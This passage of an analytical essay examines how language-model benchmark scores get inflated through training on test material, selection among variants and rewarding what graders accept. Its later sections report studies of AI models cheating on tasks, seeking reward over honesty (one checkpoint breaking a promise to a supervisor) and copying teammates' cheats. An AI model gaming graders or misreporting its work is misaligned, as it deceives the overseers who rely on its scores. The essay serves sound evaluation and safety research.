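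In a more realistic experiment, they gave three models four duplicates of each practised question per 10,000 training examples. Accuracy on the unpractised MuSR questions was 10 to 11 points higher than for models trained without duplicates. But the researchers estimated the rate of four per 10,000 from MBPP, and they found no natural duplicates of MuSR in the data they searched. The experiment therefore shows what would happen if a benchmark like MuSR became as widely imitated as basic programming exercises.

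Developers can also make the training data more like a test without writing any problems. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that ranks web documents by their similarity to benchmark examples and keeps the most similar. Even the highest-ranked documents are only moderately similar, so a search for copied text might find almost nothing, although the developers used the benchmarks to select the whole corpus.

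### Practice on the same kind of task

Even training on tasks that only resemble the test questions can have a large effect. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) tested 56 base models, with 70 million to 70 billion weights, on GSM8K and on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions about many subjects. They divided the models into those trained before and after November 2023, because around then developers' reports began to mention practices such as adding question-and-answer examples to pretraining.

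Newer models had often used more computation, so the researchers fitted this formula to separate the two effects:

accuracy = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here C is the computation used in pretraining, c is the point where models start to do better than guessing, α is how fast they improve after that, and r is the accuracy of guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average advantage of newer models for the same computation. This advantage was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

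Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then gave every model the same additional training. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems. Afterwards θ was small and no longer statistically significant. Models trained with more computation still did better, so the additional training had not simply made all models equal. It also changed the ranking on GSM8K, where models moved by 7.7 places on average and one moved by 21.

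Two further experiments support their explanation. In the first, they gave only some of the older models the practice, and those models gained an advantage over the rest similar to the one newer models had. Training all the older models again removed it. In the second, they changed the format of the tests. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no advantage when the researchers checked which answer a model rated most likely to follow the question, but had a large one when the answers were listed as options to choose from. On MMLU, removing the list of options made the advantage disappear. Newer models were apparently better at multiple-choice questions without necessarily having more knowledge, and memorized answers would not explain this pattern.

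Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider such training acceptable, or at least unavoidable, rather than misconduct, and they doubt that anyone can reliably detect it. They propose giving every model the same training of this kind before comparing them, which would correct for differences in earlier exposure without asking developers to disclose anything.

### Whether equal practice could replace disclosure

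Giving models equal practice requires suitable practice material, and the choice of material can affect their scores. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) trained one small model on four collections of reasoning problems. Its accuracy on MATH500, a mathematics benchmark, varied by more than 16 percentage points depending on the collection.

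Their alternative uses the benchmark's own questions. A model first practises on one question with a known answer. It then answers the others repeatedly, and reinforcement learning rewards whichever answer it gives most often, so the researchers don't need the correct answers to those questions. The method resembles the fault it is meant to correct, but when the researchers let models practise on only half the questions, accuracy on the other half was almost the same.

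Before this practice, models that other researchers had fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored on average 27 points higher than the original. Afterwards the difference almost vanished, although a version that had learned from the stronger model DeepSeek-R1 kept an advantage. Wang and Heckel therefore extend the earlier finding from base models to models trained for reasoning. They also found that base models scored much lower on a medical diagnosis test without practice than with it, so a low score from a model that hasn't practised can also be misleading.

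Neither method works well for leading developers' closed models, because both change a model's weights, which outsiders cannot do unless the developer lets them. The developer could do it and publish the result, but readers would again have to trust its account. Cost is a problem even for open models. Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion weights (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*), 40 times as many as the largest model in the 2024 study.

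Practice material may not exist either. Collecting 600,000 school mathematics problems is feasible, but nobody has 600,000 research-level problems or software projects that take an expert several days. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues acknowledge that such data can be expensive or unavailable, and that it would be difficult to correct for a developer's training on private data.

Equal practice also doesn't correct for memorized answers. If ERNIE has memorized GSM8K answers, training other models on different mathematics problems will not give them the same advantage. The method compares models after the same training, whereas most users want to know what a model can do as supplied. It is a good way for researchers to compare open models, but someone reading one closed developer's scores would still need to know about the model's exposure to the test questions or similar tasks.

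### What Moonshot left out of Kimi K3.1 Pro

Developers can also disclose what they excluded from training. When Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it announced that it had removed material about cyberattacks from training to limit misuse. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the results on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws. A version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released model solved 81%, and its predecessor, Kimi K3, solved 33.3%.

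Moonshot published both of the newer scores, which showed the effect of excluding the material, much as IPSL showed the effect of its choice by plotting other values for the fall speed of ice crystals. The excluded material accounted for a difference of 9.5 points. The released model still scored 47.7 points higher than Kimi K3, so most of the improvement did not depend on that material and may have come from better programming in general.

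How far readers can rely on this depends on what Moonshot counted as cyberattack material and whether the remaining programming tasks resembled the test. According to the launch post on Kimi's website, K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with much more training after pretraining. Leaving material out of that additional training would not erase what K3 had already learned about hacking.

The same launch post cites a score of 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, and there are signs that K3.1 Pro had been exposed to the test's tasks or similar ones. One task is to harmonize a melody for four voices. When Qin and colleagues asked K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it included the range of notes allowed for each voice. The hidden grading program checks these ranges, but the task does not mention them. Across 63 tasks, K3.1 Pro stated apparent hidden rules while solving nine,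 compared with one for K3.

An automatic judge made these counts, and a model might guess some of the rules, since textbooks give typical ranges for choir voices. Guessing is less likely to explain an earlier finding that Qin and colleagues cite. When Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker edited a task to contradict a hidden rule, K3.1 Pro kept following the old rule. The extra training is the most likely source of this behaviour because K3 showed much less of it, but the tests can't establish whether Moonshot knew about it.

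### What a developer can truthfully attest

A climate group can list its tuning targets because people chose them, and anyone on the team could read the list in a few minutes. The largest language models learn from far more text than anyone could read. Spiesberger and colleagues mention training runs of 30 trillion tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, one person would need about 170,000 years to read that without a break. Much of the models' exposure to test material is also accidental, so there may be no decision that anyone could recall.

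Developers can still attest to their decisions. They know, or could find out, whether they added a benchmark's practice questions to the training data, generated new problems from it, chose documents for their similarity to it, or excluded a subject. But this requires good records, and Zhang and colleagues note that training has many stages with separate datasets, and that developers may not document them well internally.

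*IndustryLLM* (2026), which describes a model for industrial purchasing, is a good example of truthful disclosure. Its developers removed exact copies of their benchmark's questions and searched for shared word sequences, but acknowledge that paraphrases may remain. They also used the model's errors on the benchmark to decide how to improve the training data. They therefore call the benchmark a "developmental diagnostic" rather than a strictly blind test.

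For accidental exposure, a developer can report only which data it searched, how, and what it found. It can't truthfully state that a model never saw a public test. The Olmo team filtered and published its data, yet Spiesberger and colleagues found exact copies of at least 49.5% of a logic benchmark, ZebraLogic, in the reinforcement learning data. The team had cited that benchmark and has since corrected the error. A developer with closed data could have made the same mistake without anyone finding out.

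A developer can more safely rule out copied questions if the test was kept private or written after the developer collected its training data, though it still can't rule out similar questions. Angulo and colleagues accept "unknown" as an answer on their proposed disclosure form, which is better than forcing a developer to guess.

Developers who report an overlap figure should also state how they measured it and what it is a percentage of. The 20,671 examples that the Nemotron developers removed were about 0.09% of the data they checked, but those examples matched 6.0% of the benchmark questions. *K2-Horizon* states that contamination is rare in all its data. A reader comparing "6.0%" with "rare" might conclude that Nemotron had greater exposure to test questions, but its developers may only have searched more thoroughly.

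## Choosing models and results by their scores

A developer could keep every test question out of its training data and still publish a score that is too high, by using scores to choose which model or result to publish. This is selection exposure, the counterpart of implicit tuning in climate models.

Besides choosing between checkpoints and data mixtures, developers decide how to run the test, including how to word the prompt, which tools to allow and how many attempts to count. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that changing a prompt's template can change a model's score and even its rank.

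Scores depend on the number of attempts even when the questions are easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on groups of four closely related questions that most people find simple. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When one success in four tries was enough, they solved every group. When they had to answer all four questions correctly on all four tries, they solved 85.8% of the groups on average. A developer could therefore truthfully report 100%, 97% or 86% for much the same performance.

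### How much luck the best of 20 adds

A model's score depends partly on which questions happen to be in the test. Suppose a model can solve 65% of all questions of a certain kind, and a benchmark contains 1,000 of them. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in the score, is

√(0.65 × 0.35 / 1,000) = 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points

Now suppose a developer scores 20 equally good variants whose chance errors are independent and normally distributed. The highest score will on average be 1.87 standard errors, or 2.8 points, too high. A developer who publishes that score would typically report about 67.8% for a model whose true level is 65%, even though every score was measured correctly.

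| Equally good variants scored | Average excess of the top score, in standard errors | In points, if the standard error is 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.8 |

The excess grows slowly, so a reader who knows roughly how many variants there were can make a fair correction.

In practice the errors are correlated, because all the variants answer the same questions and closely related models tend to get the same ones wrong. If the questions happen to be easy, every variant's score rises, so none gains an advantage over the others. If the errors of each pair of variants have a correlation of ρ, the average excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.75 halves it, from 2.8 points to 1.4. The shared error is still in the published score, but choosing between variants doesn't raise or lower it.

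The three checkpoints mentioned earlier, which solved between 60.4% and 61.4% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, may be an example. With 500 tasks, the standard error of each score is about 2.2 points, so three independent scores would usually lie further apart. This suggests that picking the best of the three added much less than the formula for independent scores predicts, though three scores are too few to establish it.

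Variants usually differ in ability too, so choosing the top scorer helps to find the best one. If the true abilities of 20 variants and the chance errors in their scores both have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the winner will score about 4 points above the average variant. Half of that lead comes from greater ability and the rest from luck, so the developer has found a better model but overstated how much better it is.

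### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

The best-known dispute about this kind of selection concerns Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models based on users' votes. A user types a prompt, reads replies from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. A statistical model then converts the votes into scores. A model that leads another by 38 points should win about 55% of their direct comparisons.

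Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies tested several unreleased variants on the site and published only their preferred variant's score. Between January and March 2025, the researchers traced 27 private variants to Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and ten to Google. Meta's total was 43 including the site's separate leaderboard for images. The researchers found none from academic laboratories. Each variant also gives its developer more prompts from real users that it can train on, so selection exposure can lead to training exposure.

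How much Meta could have gained is less clear. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect but report inconsistent gains, about 50 points from 20 variants in one place and about 100 points from ten in another. Arena, which operates the site, replied that the simulation depends entirely on an arbitrary assumption about how spread out the variants' scores are. The arithmetic above supports this objection, since the first gain implies a standard deviation of about 27 points and the second about 65.

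In a real experiment, Singh and colleagues also submitted the same model twice under different names. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between the two. Arena objected that the margins of error overlap. They do, at about 21 points either way, but a developer could still publish only the higher score. If these were the usual 95% margins, the standard error was about 11 points, and the highest of 27 identical models' scores would on average be more than 20 points too high.

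Arena itself estimates a gain of about 11 points after testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes. This implies a standard error of about 5 points, which is smaller mainly because more votes make each score more precise. The two sides therefore disagree more about how many votes a variant receives before its developer chooses than about the mathematics.

*Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from the operators, adds that the simulation fails to distinguish finding a better variant from finding a luckier one. In a second experiment, Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097. That gap is about 2.2 standard errors, so voters probably did prefer the higher-scoring version. According to The Decoder, the operators think it is good if testing helps developers suit the preferences of millions of people. This is reasonable, but the score of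 a model chosen for its appeal to these voters mainly shows that it appeals to them, and is weaker evidence that its answers are correct.

Arena has an important advantage over a fixed benchmark because people keep voting after a model's release. Those votes couldn't have influenced the developer's choice of model, so they are a new test, and the lucky part of the score shrinks as they accumulate. A benchmark with 1,000 fixed questions gets no such new data, so the luck stays in the score. Arena said that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the model's score as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes.

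The two sides also disagree about whether the practice was secret. Arena points out that it published its policy in March 2024 and that any developer could submit variants. Singh and colleagues call it an unstated policy that benefited a few companies. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with those companies, and Arena was defending its own product. But even if every developer knew the policy, the ranking did not show how many variants a developer had tested without publishing their scores. Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every score, with no option to withdraw one, and limiting each developer to about three private variants at a time.

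### Why reusing a test can be worse than picking the best

Developers usually see a score, change something and test again, sometimes for years. This can exploit chance errors much more effectively than picking the best of 20 once.

Someone could submit 100 lists of random answers to a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, then reverse every answer on any list that scores below 50%. The lists would now score about 51.3% on average. Combining them by taking the majority answer to each question would produce a score of about 60%, while the best single list would score only about 54%. On new questions, both would score 50%. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) used an attack of this type to show that a leaderboard's scores alone can leak information about hidden answers.

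Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a defence in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). Researchers can do whatever they like with the training data, but can consult the test data only through an algorithm called Thresholdout. If a result on the training data roughly matches the result on the test data, Thresholdout returns the training result, which reveals almost nothing new about the test data. Otherwise, it returns the test result with random noise added. The test data therefore stay reliable for many more questions than they otherwise would.

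Blum and Hardt's method, the Ladder, is simpler. It releases a new score only if a submission beats the previous best by a set margin, and it rounds that score. Otherwise it repeats the old best score, so a competitor can't learn from small fluctuations. With k submissions and n test questions, its largest error grows at most in proportion to

(log k / n)^(1/3)

The error of an ordinary leaderboard can grow in proportion to the square root of the number of submissions. If submissions rise from 100 to 10,000, that error can grow tenfold, while the Ladder's error bound grows by about a quarter.

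Both defences require someone other than the developer to hold the test and control what the developer learns from it. They don't work for a public benchmark that a developer runs on its own computers, because it can see every exact score.

### New test sets lowered scores but kept the ranking

Image-recognition benchmarks held up under years of reuse better than this theory might suggest. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, closely following the original procedures. Accuracy fell by 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10 and by 11% to 14% on ImageNet, but the models' ranking stayed almost the same.

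Each percentage point gained on the old test corresponded to more than a point on the new one. If years of reuse had caused the drop, the most recent improvements should have partly disappeared on the new images. Recht and colleagues concluded instead that the new images were slightly harder.

One explanation for why so little went wrong is that researchers pay attention only to clear improvements over the previous best, which has much the same effect as filtering their results through the Ladder. Another is that models trained for the same benchmark make similar predictions, so testing thousands of models gives far fewer than thousands of independent chances of a lucky score.

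A stable ranking is less reassuring to readers of an AI developer's announcement, because model A may still beat model B on a new test but fall short of the 90% score the developer reported.

### What is known about language models

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) measured the effect directly in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*. Textbooks forbid using the test set to choose hyperparameters, which are settings such as how fast a model learns. The researchers trained 36,000 small models on five benchmarks, three of them language tasks. In each run, they trained models with 30 different settings and picked the best model twice, once by score on separate validation data and once by score on the test set.

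Both methods often picked the same model. Choosing by the test gained nothing in 48% of runs on CIFAR-10, but in only 13% on MRPC, a test of recognizing paraphrases. In 20 of the 24 combinations of model design and benchmark that Fregonara and colleagues examined most closely, the average gain was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. Rankings barely changed when everyone chose by the test, but a developer that did so had an advantage over one that didn't. They therefore encourage researchers to report the practice openly.

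Comparing the gain with ordinary variation makes the gain look more harmless than it is, because ordinary variation lowers a score as often as it raises it, while choosing by the test can never lower it. The language models in this experiment had at most 142 million weights, and each run tried only 30 settings. The experiment is good evidence that a modest amount of selection does modest harm, but it doesn't show how much selection large developers do.

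Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, give a reason to expect more trouble with language models. Developers now judge a model on many tasks at once, so a model can be the best in many ways. Suppose model A has error rates of 10% and 90% on two tasks, model B has 40% on both, and model C has 90% and 10%. A is best on the first task, C is best on the second, and B has the lowest average error. Each would count as an improvement by some measure, so a developer who responds only to improvements still learns from all three models' scores.

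Allouah and Duchi proved that the Ladder's protection weakens as the number of criteria grows, and then attacked copies of four language-model benchmarks. They created programs that sent each question to one of two models at random, collected the programs' scores, and combined the programs by majority vote. When the leaderboard revealed only new records for the average score, the combined program ranked first on the reused questions but not on fresh ones in 49% of trials. When the leaderboard also revealed results by task for any submission that no earlier one had beaten on every task, this happened in 95% of trials.

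These attacks used between 2,048 and 32,768 submissions and were designed to exploit chance. Allouah and Duchi do not establish how often the same problem arises in ordinary development.

Repeating Recht's experiment would not settle the matter for language models, because a model can do worse on new questions for reasons other than selection. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) attributes inflated scores mainly to leaked test questions and excessive training on the tested tasks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* found that giving no credit for leaked questions can also change the ranking, so Recht's reassuring result may not carry over. To isolate the effect of selection, researchers would need models with known training data and a record of every score their developers had seen.

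### Choosing which benchmarks to publish

A developer can also measure one finished model on many benchmarks and publish only some of the results. Suppose the developer compares its model with an equally good rival on 20 benchmarks. Its model will lead on about ten by luck. If the developer publishes only those ten, its model will appear to win every comparison.

Choosing which benchmarks to publish favors errors that raise every variant's score, whereas choosing between variants does not. If a benchmark happens to contain questions that suit the whole family of models, every variant scores well on it, and the developer has a reason to publish it and omit others.

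Developers can have good reasons for leaving out a result. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), which introduced a much harder test, points out that leading models already scored over 90% on MMLU, so readers would learn little from another MMLU score. Some tests are expensive to run, and others turn out to contain errors. But a reader who sees only the published results can't tell whether a developer left out a score for one of these reasons or because it was embarrassing.

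### When the makers of a test choose questions that models fail

Test makers select too, and their choice of questions usually lowers scores. To build their exam of simple questions, Kelly and colleagues tried candidate questions on five models in May and June 2026: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. They kept a question only if at least one model got it wrong at least once in four tries. They then wrote variations on the questions. The finished exam has 136 groups, each with one original question and three variations (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

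Suppose a single filtering model fails 2% of the time on 900 candidate questions and 50% of the time on another 100, for an overall accuracy of 93%. About 70 of the easier questions and 94 of the harder ones would pass the filter, and the same model would get only about 70% of these right. Another model with the same overall accuracy, but which had trouble with unrelated questions, would still get about 93%.

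The real effect is probably smaller. Only one of the five models had to fail a question, so the other four may have found it easy. The variations reduce the effect further because they didn't have to pass the same filter. Still, any of those five models would probably score lower on the exam than on unfiltered simple questions, and would be at a disadvantage against models not used in the filtering. Newer models from the same companies may share some of their predecessors' weaknesses, and so some of the disadvantage. A model's failure rate on this exam therefore doesn't estimate how often it fails simple questions in general.

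*Humanity's Last Exam* used a stricter filter. According to Texas A&M's *Don't Panic* (2026), its makers removed every question that any of the tested models answered correctly. Early scores ranged from 2.7% to 8%, and later models reached about 40% to 50%. Later models clearly improved, but the early scores were low partly because the earlier models had already failed every question once.

Kelly and colleagues named the models, the dates and the rule, so readers can take the selection into account. Developers rarely have to disclose the equivalent information about their own choices.

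### What a developer should count

For each cited metric, a developer could first report how many variants it scored, including different checkpoints, data mixtures, prompts and tool settings. With that number and the standard error, a reader could estimate the most that luck is likely to have added to the score. For 20 variants and a standard error of 1.5 points, that would be about 2.8 points. The full list of scores would be more informative, because luck can add much less when choosing among 20 nearly identical checkpoints than among 20 very different models.

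The number of looks at the test is separate from the number of variants. A look is any time somebody saw a score, or read the questions a model had failed, and could then have changed something. A developer that kept improving a single variant might look at the test 100 times and report only one variant. The example with random answers shows how much 100 looks can reveal.

The third count covers the results left out, from both other benchmarks the developer ran on the model and other ways of scoring the same benchmark, and the developer should give a reason for each omission. If the developer cites the best of four attempts, it should also give the score for a single attempt.

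Any mandatory form could include these numbers, because developers can keep track of them. Evaluation software can log each run automatically, which is far easier than searching trillions of words for paraphrased questions. There are fewer records of people reading failed questions, so the reported number of looks would often be a minimum. Outsiders would also find it hard to confirm that a developer had listed every result, except on a site such as Chatbot Arena, whose operators have their own record of every variant submitted.

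## Rewarding a model for what the metric measures

A developer can keep a benchmark's questions out of the training data and publish the score of every variant, yet still have rewarded the model during training for what the benchmark measures, which is called reward exposure. Its effect is hard to interpret because reinforcement learning can make a model better at a task, teach it what the grader accepts, or both. The grader is whatever assigns the reward, usually an automatic checker or a judging model.

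### How a reward changes a model

*Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) describes a small experiment that illustrates this kind of training. The model writes 16 answers to the same prompt, and a grader gives each a numerical reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights so that answers with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely. Zhong did this with four prompts at a time for 600 training steps.

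The algorithm is called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). In its standard form, it calculates for each answer

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and four of the 16 answers are correct. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, the rewards don't differ, so the model has nothing to learn from. *TrajEvolve* (2026) describes this as a basic limitation of training agents on complex tasks, where an untrained model rarely succeeds.

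The algorithm receives only the rewards. A program that passes the checker's tests without solving the problem gets the same reward, 1.73, as a correct program.

A judging model works the same way, except that it reads the answer and chooses the score. In what he calls a toy project, Zhong trained a model on the scores it gave its own answers, from 0 to 9 with no criteria. The 60 training runs ended very differently from one another, and in one the model learned to write in its answers that they deserved "a full Band 10/10". High scores would be harder to get from a separate judge, but the model would still learn to produce whatever that judge tends to overrate.

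### Three routes from reward to a cited score

A developer can build the training environment from the same kind of task the benchmark uses. *TrajEvolve* trains agents in WebShop, a simulated online shop that researchers use as a benchmark, and reports how their success rate there rises during training. This is a fair way to compare training methods, because they all use the same environment. The success rate is weaker evidence that the agents could shop on a real website. Developers can also train on benchmark tasks by accident, as when the Olmo team's reinforcement learning data turned out to contain about half of the ZebraLogic benchmark.

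Training and evaluation can also share a grader. Search-R1, a method for training models to answer questions with a search engine, rewards an agent when its final answer exactly matches the reference answer. Researchers usually score these agents by exact match too, so any quirk of the rule affects both training and test scores. If the reference is "Paris", an agent that answers "the city of Paris" gets no reward in training, learns to shorten its answers, and then scores higher on the test without knowing more.

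Using the same judging model in training and evaluation has the same effect, though the scoring rules are vaguer. Suppose a judge tends to give confident answers one extra point out of ten. Training on its scores makes the model sound more confident, and the judge then awards the extra point in the evaluation. A different judge might not, although judges built from similar models may share the bias.

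The third route is a reward model trained on human preferences. People compare pairs of replies, and the reward model learns to give each reply a number r so that

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Chatbot Arena converts its users' votes into scores with a formula of the same form, on a scale where one unit of r equals about 174 points. A reward model that predicted these votes perfectly would therefore estimate the Arena score one reply at a time, and training a chatbot against it would raise the chatbot's Arena score almost by definition.

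Meta's Llama 4 is the best-known case of a model built to be preferred by human raters. In April 2025, Meta cited an Arena score for an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that differed from the one it released. Arena responded that Meta should have made clearer that it had customized this version to optimize for human preference. This establishes Meta's aim, but not whether its reward model was trained on Arena's votes or on similar comparisons collected elsewhere.

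### Better at the task, or better at satisfying the grader

*CO-GRAFT* (Selvendran, 2026) divides the gains of Search-R1 agents among four jobs: reasoning, deciding whether to search again or answer, writing search queries, and extracting the final answer. Selvendran had the trained agent do some of these jobs and its untrained predecessor do the rest, in all 16 combinations. The credit for each job is its Shapley value, the average improvement from handing that job to the trained agent, over every order in which the four could be handed over.

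Training raised exact-match scores by up to 32 points, but better search queries never accounted for more than 15% of the gain. In larger models, and in those that already gave well-formatted answers, answer extraction accounted for more of the gain and reasoning for less. Some of the extraction gain is real skill, since an agent has to find the right fact in the pages it retrieves, and some may come from learning the form that exact match accepts. The method can't separate these, but it shows that a higher score for a "search agent" doesn't necessarily mean it searches better.

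Checking the accepted answers by hand or with another model gives a more direct measure. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 1,518 attempts by 22 models at 23 cybersecurity tasks. Under ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheats such as looking up a published solution. More than a third of the passes therefore involved cheating. The audit covered tests, not training, but a developer who used the same checker as a training reward would have reinforced that cheating.

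Such audits tend to undercount. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats its figures as lower bounds because the model that reviews the transcripts can miss cases. The figures also depend on the definition of cheating. The institute counts an action as cheating if it goes outside the task's scope or the instructions prohibit it, so writing a poor answer to suit a lenient judge would not count.

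### An experiment on what models think their grader wants

If a grader rewards exactly what the developer intends, a model that follows the grader behaves the same as one that follows the developer. To tell the two apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues changed what models believed about the grader (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026). They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on those beliefs.

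The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, wrote thousands of artificial documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers, and trained two copies of the same model on them. One copy read that graders prefer one style of Python code while users prefer another. The other copy read the reverse. The styles were deliberately trivial, such as single or double quotation marks. If G is the grader, D the other authority and f the style, the measure is

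gap = rate of f when G prefers f and D does not − rate of f when D prefers f and G does not

A positive gap means the model agrees with the grader. For most comparisons, the researchers converted the rates to log-odds so that they could still detect changes in a style the model already used nearly all the time.

The two authorities' preferences must conflict. In early trials, the researchers described only one authority's preference, and models often inferred that everyone else shared it, so a model that switched to double quotation marks might have been trying to please users. The researchers also avoided stating the grader's preference directly in the prompt, because a capable model may recognize that as a test. They checked the method on models they had trained to please graders, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it identified the right one every time.

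They then applied it to checkpoints from an OpenAI o3 training run that included no safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the models sided with the grader more as reinforcement learning went on, though the trend varied between evaluations. There was little change in conflicts that didn't involve the grader.

In another experiment, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest, and could complete its task only by breaking the promise.

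| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when documents said graders reward completing the task | Broke it when documents said graders reward honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke the promise about as often before reading any documents as it did after reading that graders reward task completion (87%). Reading that graders reward honesty cut the rate to 9%. A developer who saw only the 9% might conclude that the model was honest.

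Deliberately training a model to cheat had a similar effect. The open model gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, while a version trained to cheat on tests shifted by 86.

These results do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released, which had safety training. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, comparing checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with automatic checks, and did not find the effect. This was a project for a training course, and Olmo may have had too little reinforcement learning to show the effect, but the failed replication is still a good reason not to assume that every model rewarded by a checker has become a reward-seeker.

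### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Biologists use the Price equation to calculate how natural selection changes the average of a trait. In its simplest form, it is

change in the trait's average = Cov(w, z) / average of w

Here z is the trait and w is how strongly selection favours whoever has it. In training, w is how much more likely each answer becomes. Suppose four of 16 answers are rewarded, and the trait is reasoning about the grader. The model does this in three of the four rewarded answers and three of the other 12, so the trait's share is 6/16, or 37.5%. If training makes each rewarded answer twice as likely relative to the rest, the share rises to 9/20, or 45%, even though nobody rewarded reasoning about the grader.

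*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested this in a simple simulation trained with GRPO. The reward depended only on the quality of an action, but a trait that tended to accompany high quality still spread, and one that tended to accompany poor quality declined. The Price equation closely tracked both changes. A trait that no action displayed could not spread, even if it would have been useful.

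*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops Trait Selection Decomposition, a general framework for measuring the separate pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. Researchers can use it to test arguments about these pressures quantitatively. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

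A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose each round of practice multiplies the odds that a model uses a successful strategy by 1.1, and a developer runs 100 rounds. A trick that works in only one environment starts at odds of 1 to 10. Working out what the grader rewards, which helps in every environment, starts at 1 to 10,000. If the developer divides the rounds equally between ten environments, the trick gets ten rounds and reaches odds of about 1 to 4, while the general strategy gets all 100 and becomes more likely than not. With a single environment, both would get 100 rounds and the trick would remain far more likely.

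An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to the same hypothesis. In that model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate if training is diverse enough. Each tenfold drop in its initial probability requires multiplying the diversity by roughly the same factor. Neither the toy model nor the Price equation shows how common reward-seeking is in commercial models, which also get training meant to prevent it.

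If the prediction is right, reporting a second test of the same skill is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because a model that has become good at working out what graders accept could do well on both tests, especially if the tests use similar graders.

### A climate model does not respond to being tested

Changing the fall speed of ice crystals has the same effect on a climate model's energy balance whether or not anyone compares the result with satellite data. Only the modellers can aim for a target, so once they have fixed the parameters, a reader who knows the targets knows the main way the observations could have shaped the result.

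An AI agent's behaviour may also depend on what it infers about the test while taking it. In Vaid (2026), *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, agents worked on shared tasks and could see their teammates' submissions. Nearly every agent copied a teammate's cheat when it was labelled as accepted. When only the label was changed to rejected, fewer agents copied the cheat, but most still did, so the label was far from the only influence.

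An agent's written reasoning doesn't always reveal such inferences. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs that it was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model never wrote about it. Anthropic also reported that suppressing Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because it indicates the model was using the representation.

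Keeping a test private only partly protects it. New questions can't have been in the training data, but the agent may recognize the kind of test and infer how someone will score it. In climate-modeling terms, the questions are use-novel, meaning they weren't used to build the model, but the grading may not be.

Models differ greatly in how often they cheat. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure this with private test items. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test covers 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. The table combines rates from Gray Swan's page with others from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

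| Model | Developer | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
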